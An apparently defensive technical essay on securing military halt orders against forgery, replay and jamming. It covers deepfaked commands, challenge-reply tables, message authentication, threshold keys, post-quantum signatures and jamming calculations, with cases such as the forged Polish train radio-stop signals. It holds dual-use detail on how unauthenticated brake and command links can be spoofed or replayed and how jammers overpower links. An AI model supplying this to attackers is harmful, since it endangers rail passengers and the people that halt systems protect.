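Corona's planners also hoped to break the trust between pilots and their controllers. No one measured whether they succeeded, but an earlier episode suggests that a weak attack can break trust. In 1940 German bombers followed radio beams to British cities, and the British tried to jam the beams. The historian Alfred Price, in a talk published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2003), reports that the crews could usually hear the beams through the interference. Most still refused to follow them over England. The crews had realized from the jamming that the British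 knew where the beams were, and they feared that night fighters would be waiting.

Forged halt orders can cause crews to distrust and ignore real ones. Suppose headquarters sends a genuine halt order on 1 in 100 missions and the enemy sends a forged one on 1 in 10,000. A crew that hears a halt order can be 99 per cent sure that it is real. If the enemy starts forging orders on 1 in 20 missions, that figure drops to 17 per cent. Crews would then have good reason to ignore halt orders, including real ones. The enemy can achieve this without fooling anyone, and may even prefer its forgeries to be detected.

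In North Africa, the genuine sender had to respond to the forgeries by broadcasting "Disregard last order", which used up more time. The troops also learned from these broadcasts that an order might be withdrawn a moment later.

The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda is the extreme case of a soldier rejecting a genuine halt order because he expected forgeries and had no way to test it. His superiors sent him to the Philippine island of Lubang in 1944 with orders not to surrender. Within months of the war's end, aircraft dropped leaflets carrying a surrender order from the Japanese general commanding in the Philippines. Onoda and his companions examined them and decided they were an Allied trick. Search parties, newspapers and family letters did not change his mind, and the group went on killing islanders. Onoda stopped in March 1974, when his former commander, by then a bookseller, travelled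 to the island and read him the order in person.

### Cloned voices and surrender videos

Forging an order by voice or video no longer requires a gifted mimic. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website that showed President Zelensky telling soldiers to lay down their arms. The head sat oddly on the body and the voice was too deep. Ukrainian officials had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect such a fake, and Zelensky quickly posted his own video denying it. No unit is known to have obeyed the forged order.

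The fake was crude and the warning was well timed, so the episode is a poor guide to how well a better fake would work. Zelensky also had a working connection and an audience looking for his reply, but a brigade cut off by jamming would not have received it. The brigade's safest protection would have been a standing rule that no order to stop fighting is valid if it comes by television or social media.

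Some later impostors have aimed at smaller audiences. In February 2025 fraudsters cloned the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and phoned wealthy business people to ask for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. One victim sent nearly a million euros. During the fighting between India and Pakistan that May, a doctored video showed Pakistan's military spokesman, a lieutenant general, admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. In June someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, using an AI-generated voice. A private call to a senior person is also the obvious way to deliver a forged halt order, though none of these incidents involved one.

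People are not good at telling synthetic speech from real speech. Kimberly Mai and colleagues played both kinds, in English and Mandarin, to 529 listeners, who spotted the fakes 73 per cent of the time (*Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, 2023). Letting them hear examples beforehand helped only slightly. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested clones of specific people's voices in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Listeners thought a clone and a real recording of the person it imitated were the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time.

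Cloning software has improved since these experiments. The participants also knew that some clips were fake, while an officer under fire is listening to a poor radio signal that hides many of the clues. However, the participants were mostly judging strangers, and someone who has worked with a commander for years might do better. Even so, listening alone is a weak check. In the example of one forgery every 20 missions, a crew that caught 60 per cent of fakes and never doubted a real voice could be only 33 per cent sure that an order it accepted was real. A check that a forger passes once in 1,000 attempts would raise that to 99.5 per cent.

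### Procedures for human receivers

Machines can run such a check with cryptographic tags. People on a voice radio can use a printed table.

A crew can check a halt order by challenge and reply. Headquarters and the crew hold identical tables of random letters, with 26 rows and 26 columns. When an order arrives, the crew picks a row and a column, say K and T, and asks the sender for the letter where they meet. A forger without the table has a 1 in 26 chance of guessing right, and three questions reduce that to 1 in 17,576. Both sides cross out each square after use so that an eavesdropper can't reuse the answer, and a new table replaces the old one at a fixed time in case someone has captured a copy.

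The receiver must choose the question, because a proof that the sender offers unasked may be a recording. A forger can also call the real headquarters, pose as the crew, ask the same question and pass the answer back. Requiring a reply within a few seconds makes this harder. A separate table for halt orders protects better, because headquarters answers from it only when it has ordered a halt.

In a **call-back**, the receiver ends the call and contacts the supposed sender through a number or frequency the receiver already had, never one supplied in the message. This would probably have exposed the false Crosetto and the false Rubio at once. A call-back by radio gives little protection if the enemy controls the relay station that carries both calls. A night-fighter pilot who doubted a fog warning could have asked the airfield's own tower, provided Kingsdown was not also on that frequency.

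Two-person confirmation requires either that two people check the order separately before the unit acts on it, or that two officers at headquarters each confirm it. The two confirmations must be independent. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about 25 million dollars after a video call in which the company's finance chief, several colleagues and everyone else but the employee were fake. Several people on one call count as a single channel, so the second confirmation has to arrive by another route. As with requiring two channels to agree, this makes units more likely to miss genuine halt orders.

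A unit needs to know in advance what to do during the minutes it takes to verify a stand-down order. The sensible default is to pause any action it can resume later, without taking steps it can't undo. An artillery battery holds its fire but stays in position with its guns loaded, and it may still defend itself. A fighter circles instead of landing, because once it has landed it will not catch the bombers again.

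Whether even a pause is worthwhile depends on the odds. If q is the probability that the order is genuine, the unit should pause when

q × (harm done by carrying on) > (1 − q) × (harm done by pausing)

with both harms counted only over the minutes of the check. At the 17 per cent in the example, carrying on would have to be about five times as harmful as pausing. That is easily true of a planned strike on a town where a cease-fire may have begun. It is not true of an air-defence crew with missiles inbound, which should keep firing while someone else makes the call.

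The rule also needs a limit. If a battery pauses for five minutes after each unconfirmed order, an enemy can silence it for an hour with twelve forgeries. Commanders should therefore fix how long the battery waits and what it does if no answer comes. After one failed challenge, the battery should not pause in response to further orders on the same channel until the sender has passed a check.

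## Authenticating the halt order and blocking replays

An automatic receiver can only run the checks its designers gave it, whereas a crew can question an order that sounds wrong. The radio system for stopping Polish trains in an emergency has long had no check on the sender. Railway workers send the "radio-stop" signal when they see danger, but trains within range brake no matter who sends it.

### Two railway links without authentication

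On the night of 25/26 August 2023, someone used the signal to stop more than 20 trains around Szczecin, in north-western Poland. Traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., the Ukrainian transport portal CFTS reported, but false signals then stopped trains in other regions. The signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over the weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023), and Reuters (2023) reported another 25 on the Tuesday. Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer. The attackers needed no inside knowledge, because Polish radio and railway forums had described the signal for years, according to the researcher Lukasz Olejnik, quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (2023).

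American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last car reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed that an attacker can forge these commands. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) explains that the link relies on a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the message with a fixed formula. A checksum catches accidental errors, but the formula uses no secret key, so an attacker can calculate a correct one too. A forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no attack that had used the flaw when it last updated the advisory in September 2025.

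The industry had known about the flaw for much longer. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* traces the first report to 2005. The researcher Neil Smith found the flaw again in 2012. He says the Association of American Railroads wanted proof from real trains, which nobody could safely provide. A CISA official told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to the rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, but Smith says a cheap attack from far away would work.

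### What the railways have fixed since

Poland has fixed part of its network. Radio Kraków reported in 2023 that the track operator, PKP PLK, would speed up its switch from analogue to digital radio. In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry, Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), told parliament that the operator was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle a harder-to-imitate stop signal. The operator can switch off the old system only when the digital one is running, and the ministry could not say when that would be. In the meantime, one man stopped trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year before the police and the security agency ABW caught him in the act.

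Poland's digital railway radio system, GSM-R, was due to enter full service on about 1,500 km of line on 8 March 2026. It greatly reduces the risk of false alarms, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). Railway PRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* reports that the whole project covers about 14,000 km. By October the operator had finished tests on the Central Railway Line, according to Telecompaper's *PKP completes GSM-R tests on new high-speed train line*. Digital radio can also stop trains when it fails, as it did in Germany on 23 June 2026, when a failure of the railways' digital communications halted trains across the country for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026).

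Progress in the United States is harder to see. The railroad association chose a new radio standard in April 2025, and Ondas (2025), a company that sells such networks, estimated that about 70,000 devices would need upgrading. SecurityWeek reported that the work should begin in 2026, but by early December no report had been found that it had begun. In *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*, Stephens (2025) reports that the association's spokeswoman said the next generation could improve communication and reliability but gave no date for it. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, knows of no planned software fix because the flaw is in the protocol that every manufacturer follows. A weapon designer who leaves authentication until later may likewise have to replace thousands of receivers.

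### The fields of a halt message

A properly authenticated halt order can be very short. The one below takes up 248 bits, or 31 bytes. The field sizes are illustrative.

| Field | Size | Attack it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | 16 bits | Using a junior officer's stolen key to stop units outside that officer's command |
| Which units must obey | 32 bits | Redirecting an order for one drone to the whole fleet |
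| What they must do | 8 bits | Changing "fly home" to "self-destruct" |
| Counter or time | 32 bits | Replaying an old order |
| Expiry | 32 bits | Holding back a genuine order and delivering it hours later |
| Authentication tag | 128 bits | Forging an order or altering any of the other fields |

The tag has to cover every other field, because an enemy can change any field it leaves out. The receiver uses the sender's name, which proves nothing by itself, to pick the key for checking the tag, and then to look up which units that officer may stop and how.

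An encrypted halt order still needs an authentication tag. Encryption hides the order's contents, which need not be secret, but does not prove who wrote them. With some ciphers, an enemy who cannot read a message can still flip chosen bits in it.

### How long the tag should be

If 1,000 receivers have separate keys and each allows 100 tries, an enemy guessing 32-bit tags has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of at least one success. This is the same chance as for Frankel's random missile codes. With 64-bit tags, the chance falls to about 5 in 10¹⁵.

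Separate keys also limit the effect of a lucky guess to one receiver. If all 1,000 receivers shared a key, an enemy could spread its guesses among them and, once one accepted a forged fleet-wide order, send the same order to the rest.

The longer tag also means the receiver no longer needs to shut off after 100 failures, a limit an enemy could exploit to block a genuine order. If each of the 1,000 receivers checked 1,000 guesses a second without limit, in 72 minutes an enemy could make as many guesses as there are 32-bit tags, but doing the same for 64-bit tags would take about 585,000 years. The extra 32 bits take a fifth of a second to send even at 160 bits a second, the speed of Frankel's link.

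### Shared keys and signatures

In the simplest design, every drone in the fleet holds the same secret key as headquarters, so an enemy who captures one drone and reads its key can forge halt orders for all of them. If each of 1,000 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being captured with its key readable, the chance that at least one is captured this way is 63 per cent. Chips that erase their keys when someone opens them lower the risk for each drone, but the fleet's security still depends on every chip working.

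If each drone has its own key, capturing one drone compromises only that drone. But headquarters then has to compute a different tag for each drone. A halt order for 1,000 drones needs 1,000 tags of 128 bits, which take about 13 minutes to send at 160 bits a second.

A public-key signature avoids both problems. Headquarters signs one order for the whole fleet, and a captured drone contains only the public key, which can't be used to sign orders. Common elliptic-curve signatures are 64 bytes long, so sending the whole order over the same slow link takes about four seconds, however many drones receive it.

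Signatures also help an inquiry into a disputed halt, because only someone with the private key could have signed the order. With a shared key, anyone who held a copy, including whoever captured a drone, could have produced the order's authentication tag. Each drone should also use its own key to confirm a halt, so that someone who captures it can forge only that drone's confirmation.

The public key does not have to be secret, but the designer must prevent anyone from replacing it, because a technician who can load a different key into a drone can choose whose halt orders it accepts.

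### Stopping the replay of an old order

A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that cryptography alone would not protect trackside emergency buttons. Most of them probably lack an accurate clock, so someone could press a button, record the valid signal and use it later to stop other trains.

An enemy can turn back a drone force by replaying a genuine order. Suppose headquarters ends an exercise in March with a signed order for all drones to fly home, and a rival country's ship records it. In September the two countries are at war, and the rival transmits the recording during an attack. The signature is still genuine, so the drones fly home unless they can tell that the order is old.

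A counter is the simplest protection against replays. The March order carries the number 41, and each drone stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number is not higher. Drones that took part in the exercise therefore reject the recording. A drone that was in a workshop in March, or left the factory in June, may have only 37 stored and will then accept the recording. Ground crews can prevent this by loading the current number before every launch.

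A counter does not show how old an order is. If the enemy records order 42 while jamming it, no drone receives it, so the enemy can replay it successfully months later unless it carries an expiry time. Counters can also cause missed halts. A receiver that accepts only the next number will reject every later order after missing one, so it should accept any higher number. But then an insider can block all later orders by sending one with the highest possible number. Limiting how far the number may jump prevents this, but a drone long out of contact may then reject a genuine order.

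A drone with a clock compares the time in the order with its own time. An order from March that was valid for ten minutes has no effect in September, even on a new drone that has never received an order. But many drones take their time from navigation satellites, and an enemy who can imitate those signals may be able to set a drone's clock back to March. An enemy who wants the drone to keep fighting could instead set its clock forward, so that genuine halt orders seem to have expired. Authenticated navigation signals make both attacks harder.

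A drone does not need satellite time for this purpose. A cheap quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts in a million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, so it would take almost a year to use up a ten-minute margin. Ground crews can set the clock from a trusted source before launch, and the drone can refuse any in-flight correction larger than normal drift could explain. But a clock alone cannot block a quick replay. If headquarters halts the force at noon and sends a resume order at 12:05, the enemy can replay the halt order at 12:06, while it is still within its ten-minute life. A counter would block that replay, so a good design uses both a clock and a counter.

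In the third method, a one-time challenge, the drone sends headquarters a fresh random number, which headquarters includes in the signed order. The March recording contains the wrong number, so the drone rejects it. This method needs no clock or memory of past orders, but it needs a two-way link. The drone has no advance notice of a halt order, so headquarters has to announce one, wait for the challenge and then reply. If each of the three messages has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, all three arrive only 73 per cent of the time, and missed halts rise from 10 to 27 per cent. Transmitting the challenge may also reveal the drone's location.

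Most of the benefit is available without the radio exchange. The drone can generate its random number on the ground, and the crew can send it to headquarters by cable. Any halt order for that flight must then contain the number, so the drone will reject orders recorded on earlier flights, while the counter blocks replays during the flight. But an order to the whole fleet must include every drone's number, unless all the drones launched for one operation share one.

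### Who holds the keys

Digital signatures concentrate the risk in the private key at headquarters. Anyone who steals the key can halt the whole force, and if its only holder dies or loses contact, nobody can issue a valid halt order.

Threshold signatures spread both risks, much as Frankel's n-of-m scheme does for destruct codes. If five officers each have a device with a share of the key, any three of the devices can exchange short messages to produce one ordinary signature. Unlike with Frankel's codes, nobody has to reassemble the key, even to sign an order. One such scheme, FROST, which the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024, needs two rounds of messages. The devices can complete the first round in advance, but they still have to reach one another when the halt is urgent.

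The number of officers required determines which error is more likely. Like the earlier example of five control centres, the table uses an invented 10 per cent chance each for theft and lost contact.

| Officers needed | A thief can forge an order | A genuine order is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

In a war the failures would not be independent, since one strike on a headquarters could kill several officers. The holders should therefore work in different places and over different networks, and each needs a named successor. The devices can also periodically issue new shares of the same key, which makes the old shares useless to a thief. The drones need no update because the public key stays the same.

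If a key is stolen, headquarters has to revoke it by telling every drone to stop accepting it. The enemy may forge or jam that order too. If the stolen key could sign revocations, the thief could use it to cancel the replacement, so a separate key, kept offline and used for nothing else, should sign them. In case the revocation is jammed, each working key can have an expiry date, so that a drone out of contact eventually stops accepting a stolen one. But if keys expire too soon, a unit with outdated keys may reject a genuine halt order. Crews can load fresh keys at launch into drones that fly for hours, but a missile may sit in a silo for months, so its old and new keys have to overlap for a while, and a thief can use the old one during that time.

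The order to resume fighting needs at least as much protection as the halt order. If it is easier to forge, an enemy can cancel a genuine halt, perhaps during a cease-fire, and the drones will attack people who believe they are safe. The resume order should also contain the number of the halt it cancels, so that a resume order that arrives late cannot undo a newer halt.

An attacker can exploit a force that is much harder to restart than to halt. Suppose two officers can stop an air-defence force in ten seconds, but restarting it takes four officers and 20 minutes. A thief with two shares of the signing key can then keep the force switched off by sending one message every 20 minutes. After a suspicious halt, headquarters should revoke the key that signed the order and have a replacement ready before the force resumes.

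### Three standards in use

Many small drones communicate by MAVLink, an open protocol whose second version can authenticate messages by signing them. The sender adds 13 bytes containing a link number, a 48-bit timestamp and a 48-bit tag computed with a shared 256-bit key. The receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is not newer than the last one on the same stream, or if it is more than a minute behind the receiver's clock. These checks block a replay of the recording from March, provided the drone's clock is right. Signing is optional, however, and if a whole fleet uses the same key, an enemy who captures one drone may be able to extract it. A halt mechanism built on MAVLink needs at least a separate key for each drone and a setting that rejects unsigned commands.

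Spacecraft operators have a more elaborate standard, the Space Data Link Security Protocol, from the committee where the major space agencies agree on data formats. It adds a header with a key identifier and a sequence number, and a trailer with the tag. The receiver accepts only sequence numbers that are higher than the last and within a set range. The committee has also written procedures for activating and replacing keys by radio, which matter more for a satellite because no technician can visit it.

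The system most similar to a weapon's halt mechanism is the flight termination system on a test range. Older American receivers responded to combinations of audio tones, much as Polish trains do. The newer Enhanced Flight Termination System sends encrypted digital commands addressed to a particular vehicle. Its designers chose triple DES, a cipher that NIST, the US standards agency, has not allowed for encrypting new data since the end of 2023. A receiver can therefore stay in use after its cipher loses official approval, although this does not mean that an enemy could break a command during a short test flight.

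### Post-quantum signatures and long service lives

Weapons can stay in service for decades. The Minuteman III missile has been on duty since 1970, and a weapon bought in 2027 with a 30-year life will still have to check halt orders in 2057. Today's usual signatures rely on elliptic curves or RSA, and a large quantum computer could work out the private key behind them from the public key stored in every weapon. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST plans to replace such methods. NIST's main new signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

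A future quantum computer that can break today's public-key cryptography threatens old secrets more than old halt orders. An enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them decades later, but a forged signature is useful only while weapons still accept the key. Owners therefore need to switch to quantum-resistant signatures before a quantum computer can break the key, unless the weapon is retired first. Recordings are a greater risk if owners send new shared keys over the air under a vulnerable public-key method, because an enemy may later recover those keys and forge orders with any that are still in use.

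Findings from 2026 make it harder to rely on a single replacement. In July, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one of its models to weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). No production system was affected. In November, the company found a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice behind ML-DSA, which a panel of cryptographers assessed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the sizes now in use, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA. But the computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice components than experts had expected, and the panel thinks others will soon improve the attack.

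NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organizations to speed up the move anyway, starting with high-risk systems. On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected systems, so a designer cannot tell whether a particular halt link is among them.

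Most new equipment for US national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. The National Security Agency wants owners to triage equipment that they cannot patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). It also warned that some of what they buy today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Press accounts differ on the wider federal deadline. Otto gives 2030, while Matishak and Martin give 2035 overall and 2031 for digital signatures on the most important systems.

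Replacing the algorithm makes halt orders longer. The table below shows how long an order takes to send at 160 bits a second, with 15 bytes for the other fields.

| Proof of origin | Size | Time to send the order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-key tag, one drone | 16 bytes | 1.6 seconds |
| Shared-key tags, 1,000 drones with separate keys | 16,000 bytes | 13 minutes |
| Elliptic-curve signature | 64 bytes | 4 seconds |
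| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 bytes | 2 minutes |
| ML-DSA, largest version | 4,627 bytes | 4 minutes |
| SLH-DSA, a standard that relies only on hash functions, smallest version | 7,856 bytes | 7 minutes |

On an ordinary drone link of 100,000 bits a second, an order with the smallest ML-DSA signature takes a fifth of a second to send, so its size hardly matters. On the slow links that designers use to get through jamming, a halt order that takes four minutes to send may arrive too late. CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level that each application can support, which on such a link may be the lowest.

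A halt order sent over a low-bandwidth link may not need a signature. Shared-key tags are in little danger from quantum computers if the keys are 256 bits long, and for fewer than about 150 drones, sending a separate tag to each takes less time than sending one ML-DSA signature. For a larger force, headquarters can choose a random 256-bit number before launch and give each drone only the number's hash, which is practically impossible to reverse. To halt the force, headquarters broadcasts the number, and each drone hashes it and checks that the result matches. A captured drone reveals only the hash. The method works once, for one action fixed in advance, and anyone who hears the number can repeat it to other drones prepared with the same hash. It therefore suits an order to stop everything, with a new number for each operation.

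Where there is room for the signatures, CIRG encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Headquarters could sign each order with both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key, and the weapon would obey only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to defeat both schemes. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, a June 2026 paper, considers double signing as a way to limit the harm from faults in new post-quantum software, which may be a nearer danger than new mathematical attacks. But a bug that makes the weapon reject either genuine signature causes a missed halt, so testers have to try valid orders as thoroughly as forged ones.

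CIRG also recommends systems in which owners can replace a scheme quickly. For a weapon, that means spare memory and processing power for longer signatures, and a receiver that technicians can update without rebuilding the weapon. Updates need stronger protection than any single halt order, since whoever controls them can change the keys. A signature based only on hash functions suits updates, because an update can take seven minutes to arrive without doing harm. A small drone that will last a few months can use a fixed algorithm if the next batch has a better one. A missile that cannot accept updates needs a replaceable receiver, and its owner should budget for replacing that receiver more than once.

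## Getting a genuine halt order through jamming

A halt order with a valid signature still has to reach the weapon. It gets through only if its signal is strong enough relative to the jamming at the weapon's antenna.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

The jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S, is the jammer's power at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal there. Engineers usually give it in decibels. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so 20 decibels means 100 times and 30 means 1,000 times. In open space

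J/S = (P_J × G_J × g_J / R_J²) ÷ (P_S × G_S × g_S / R_S²)

where J marks the jammer and S the genuine sender. P is transmitter power, G is how strongly the transmitting antenna concentrates that power towards the weapon, g is how well the weapon's own antenna receives from that direction, and R is the distance. Doubling the jammer's power adds 3 decibels, while halving its distance adds 6.

Distance matters even more near the ground, where reflections make signal strength fall with roughly the fourth power of distance. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, works through a case in which an 8-watt jammer 4 km from a radio overpowers a 5-watt sender 3 km away, mainly because the jammer's antenna is higher. The two signals are equally strong if the sender moves to 2.5 km from the radio. If the jammer then moves up to 3 km, the sender has to move to 1.9 km to match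 it.

Jamming affects receivers, so a jammer close to a drone can block every order to it while the operator, 20 km away, still gets the drone's video. Clear video therefore doesn't prove that a halt order would reach the drone.

### A 12-watt satellite link against a 1-kilowatt jammer

Frankel's proposed link for destroying missiles in flight shows how large the numbers can be. Its 12-watt satellite transmitter, 42,000 km away, delivers about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts to the missile's receiver. Suppose an enemy has a 1-kilowatt jammer that radiates equally in all directions, 1,000 km from the missile and in line of sight. The missile's antenna has an effective area of about 8 × 10⁻⁴ square metres, so it picks up

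1,000 × 8 × 10⁻⁴ / (4π × (10⁶)²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts

of jamming. That is about 1,000 times the signal, or 30 decibels more, and the order is lost.

The sender can recover by spreading the signal over a much wider band, as USAFA's *EP for Communications*, a US Air Force Academy course text, explains:

1. The sender multiplies each bit by a fast, random-looking sequence of pluses and minuses, called chips. With 10,000 chips per bit, a signal of 160 bits per second takes up about 1.6 megahertz instead of 160 hertz.
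2. The receiver holds the same sequence and multiplies whatever arrives by it, in step with the sender.
3. The chips of the genuine signal now line up and add together into a strong, narrow signal.
4. The jamming doesn't match the sequence, so the same multiplication smears it across the whole 1.6 megahertz. Only about a ten-thousandth of it stays in the narrow band that the receiver keeps.

The improvement, called processing gain, is 40 decibels here. It leaves the order 10 decibels above the jamming, the tenfold margin that Frankel wanted for good reception.

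That leaves no margin. *EW 102*, a textbook on electronic warfare, calculates the jamming a link can survive as the processing gain minus both the required signal-to-noise ratio and the system's losses. With a processing gain of 40 decibels and a required ratio of 10 decibels, this link can survive 30 decibels of jamming if there are no losses. Frankel also allowed for tenfold losses, which would lower the figure to 20 decibels if they all occurred. The jammer then blocks the order from anywhere within about 3,000 km.

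At 10 km the jammer is 100 times closer than in the first case, so its signal is 10,000 times stronger and J/S is 70 decibels. Spreading offsets 40 of those decibels, so the jamming is still 1,000 times stronger than the order. A jammer on the ground can't get that close to a warhead coasting through space, but drones routinely fly within 10 km of jammers. To overcome this jammer by spreading alone, the sender would need 16 gigahertz of bandwidth, more than five times the frequency of the radio wave that carries the order.

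### Why a short order can survive when video cannot

Processing gain is the bandwidth divided by the data rate, so a sender who can't get more bandwidth can send more slowly. If the jammer is 100 km away, J/S is 50 decibels. Sending 1.6 bits per second over the same 1.6 megahertz gives a gain of 60 decibels, which is enough. The 248-bit halt order described earlier would then take about two and a half minutes. With the jammer at 10 km, it would take more than four hours.

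Video can't be slowed down like this. A digital video feed of 5 million bits per second carries about 31,000 times as much data as a link of 160 bits per second, so with the same power and bandwidth it has 45 decibels less protection against jamming.

Ukrainian drone units have seen the same difference. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes a visit in January 2026 to a workshop where engineers adapted cheap civilian control radios. The radios had proved remarkably resistant to Russian jamming, but video was still a serious weakness. One engineer explained that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot, not seize the drone. This is the experience of one skilled unit, and other units may have worse radios. But it suggests that a drone whose pilot sees only static may still be able to receive a halt order, provided that video and halt orders use separate links.

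Long signatures remove some of this advantage. Sending an order with the smallest ML-DSA signature in the same time as one with an elliptic-curve signature reduces protection by 15 decibels.

Spreading also depends on keeping the chip sequence secret. An enemy who extracts it from a captured drone can transmit jamming that matches it, which removes most of the processing gain. A public-key signature does not solve this, because the drone has to hold the same sequence as the sender. Crews should therefore load a new sequence before each operation.

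### Other ways through, and their limits

**Frequency hopping** makes the sender and receiver jump between channels on a shared secret schedule. A jammer that doesn't know the schedule has to cover many channels at once. Covering ten times the bandwidth leaves about a tenth of the power in each channel, as USAFA's *Electromagnetic Attack* explains. The jammer can also concentrate on some channels, but repeating the order helps. If the jammer blocks 30 per cent of the channels and the sender repeats the order on five picked at random, all five copies are lost only 0.24 per cent of the time. Hopping fails if the jammer is close enough to swamp the whole band, or fast enough to detect each hop and follow it. The schedule also has to be unpredictable. Schwennesen notes that the hopping in the Ukrainian radios is predictable enough for an enemy to imitate in theory, though the Russians seemed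 much better at noise jamming.

**Steerable antennas** combine the signals from several small antennas so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out. Four antennas can cancel about three jammers. They can't help when the jammer and the sender lie in the same direction, and Schwennesen describes them as expensive and demanding on the processor. Frankel instead specified an antenna that receives equally from all directions, so that the missile would not have to track the satellite, but this antenna also receives the jamming at full strength. A cheap compromise for a drone is an antenna on its back that receives mainly from above, with the airframe shielding it from jammers on the ground.

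**Protected military satellites**, such as the American AEHF series, hop across about a gigahertz of spectrum and use narrow beams. Spreading 160 bits per second over a gigahertz gives 68 decibels of gain. Their terminals are too large and costly for small drones, so these satellites are more useful for reaching headquarters, ships and large aircraft. Lower orbits also help. Frankel calculated that a satellite 2,000 km up would need a twenty-fifth of the power, so with the full 12 watts its order would arrive 14 decibels stronger. Commercial networks such as Starlink fly lower still, but Russia has built jammers against them. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes one that costs 1.5 million dollars, is a large target for the drones it is meant to stop, and does not work reliably.

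Radio signals at **very low frequencies**, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, travel thousands of kilometres and reach submarines several metres under water. An enemy far away would need a huge transmitter to jam them. But the link carries at most a few hundred bits per second. At 50 bits per second, an order with an elliptic-curve signature takes 13 seconds to send, and one with the smallest ML-DSA signature takes six and a half minutes. The transmitters need masts hundreds of metres high, which an enemy can easily find and bomb. The method suits submarines and missile silos better than drones, whose motors make electrical noise at these frequencies.

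**Relays** can transmit the order from closer to the drone. If a 12-watt relay with a simple antenna and the kilowatt jammer are both 10 km from the drone, J/S drops from 70 decibels to 19. With 40 decibels of gain, the order arrives 21 decibels above the jamming. The U.S. Army's 2023 manual on electronic warfare techniques, *ATP 3-12.3*, includes such relays among its remedies for jamming. In Ukraine, Schwennesen saw relays that join mobile-phone networks, Wi-Fi and cable into one chain. The Russians use Chinese modems to link their drones to one another, according to Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly*. But a relay must receive the order before it can pass it on, and its transmissions reveal its location. An enemy who hijacks a relay can't forge a signed order but can withhold a genuine one.

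**Fibre-optic control** replaces the radio link with a thin glass cable that the drone unwinds behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable limits the drone's range, height and agility. A 50 km spool that used to cost about 300 dollars now costs about 2,500, the Kyiv Independent reports, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little as 350. Both sides buy most of their cable from China. The cable is an excellent halt link until it snaps, when the operator loses the video, the controls and the means of halting all at once. A small radio receiver used only for halt orders would cover that case.

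The U.S. Army also tells radio operators to transmit at the lowest power that works, which makes them harder to locate and leaves power in reserve for overcoming jamming. Sending a halt order is a good reason to use that reserve. The Army's manual also warns that some jamming makes no audible noise, so the radio seems normal but receives nothing. Because a quiet channel may still be jammed, headquarters should keep repeating a halt order until the weapon confirms it.

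### Jammed drones in Ukraine

Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen interviewed 28 people in Kyiv in the autumn of 2025, including drone operators and military planners, for *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (2026). They report that jamming constantly brings down reconnaissance and strike drones. One operator described losing 15 small reconnaissance drones in a day. The researchers did not visit the front. The accounts also don't show how often jamming blocks a short command as opposed to video or satellite navigation, so a designer can't derive the probability of a missed halt order from them.

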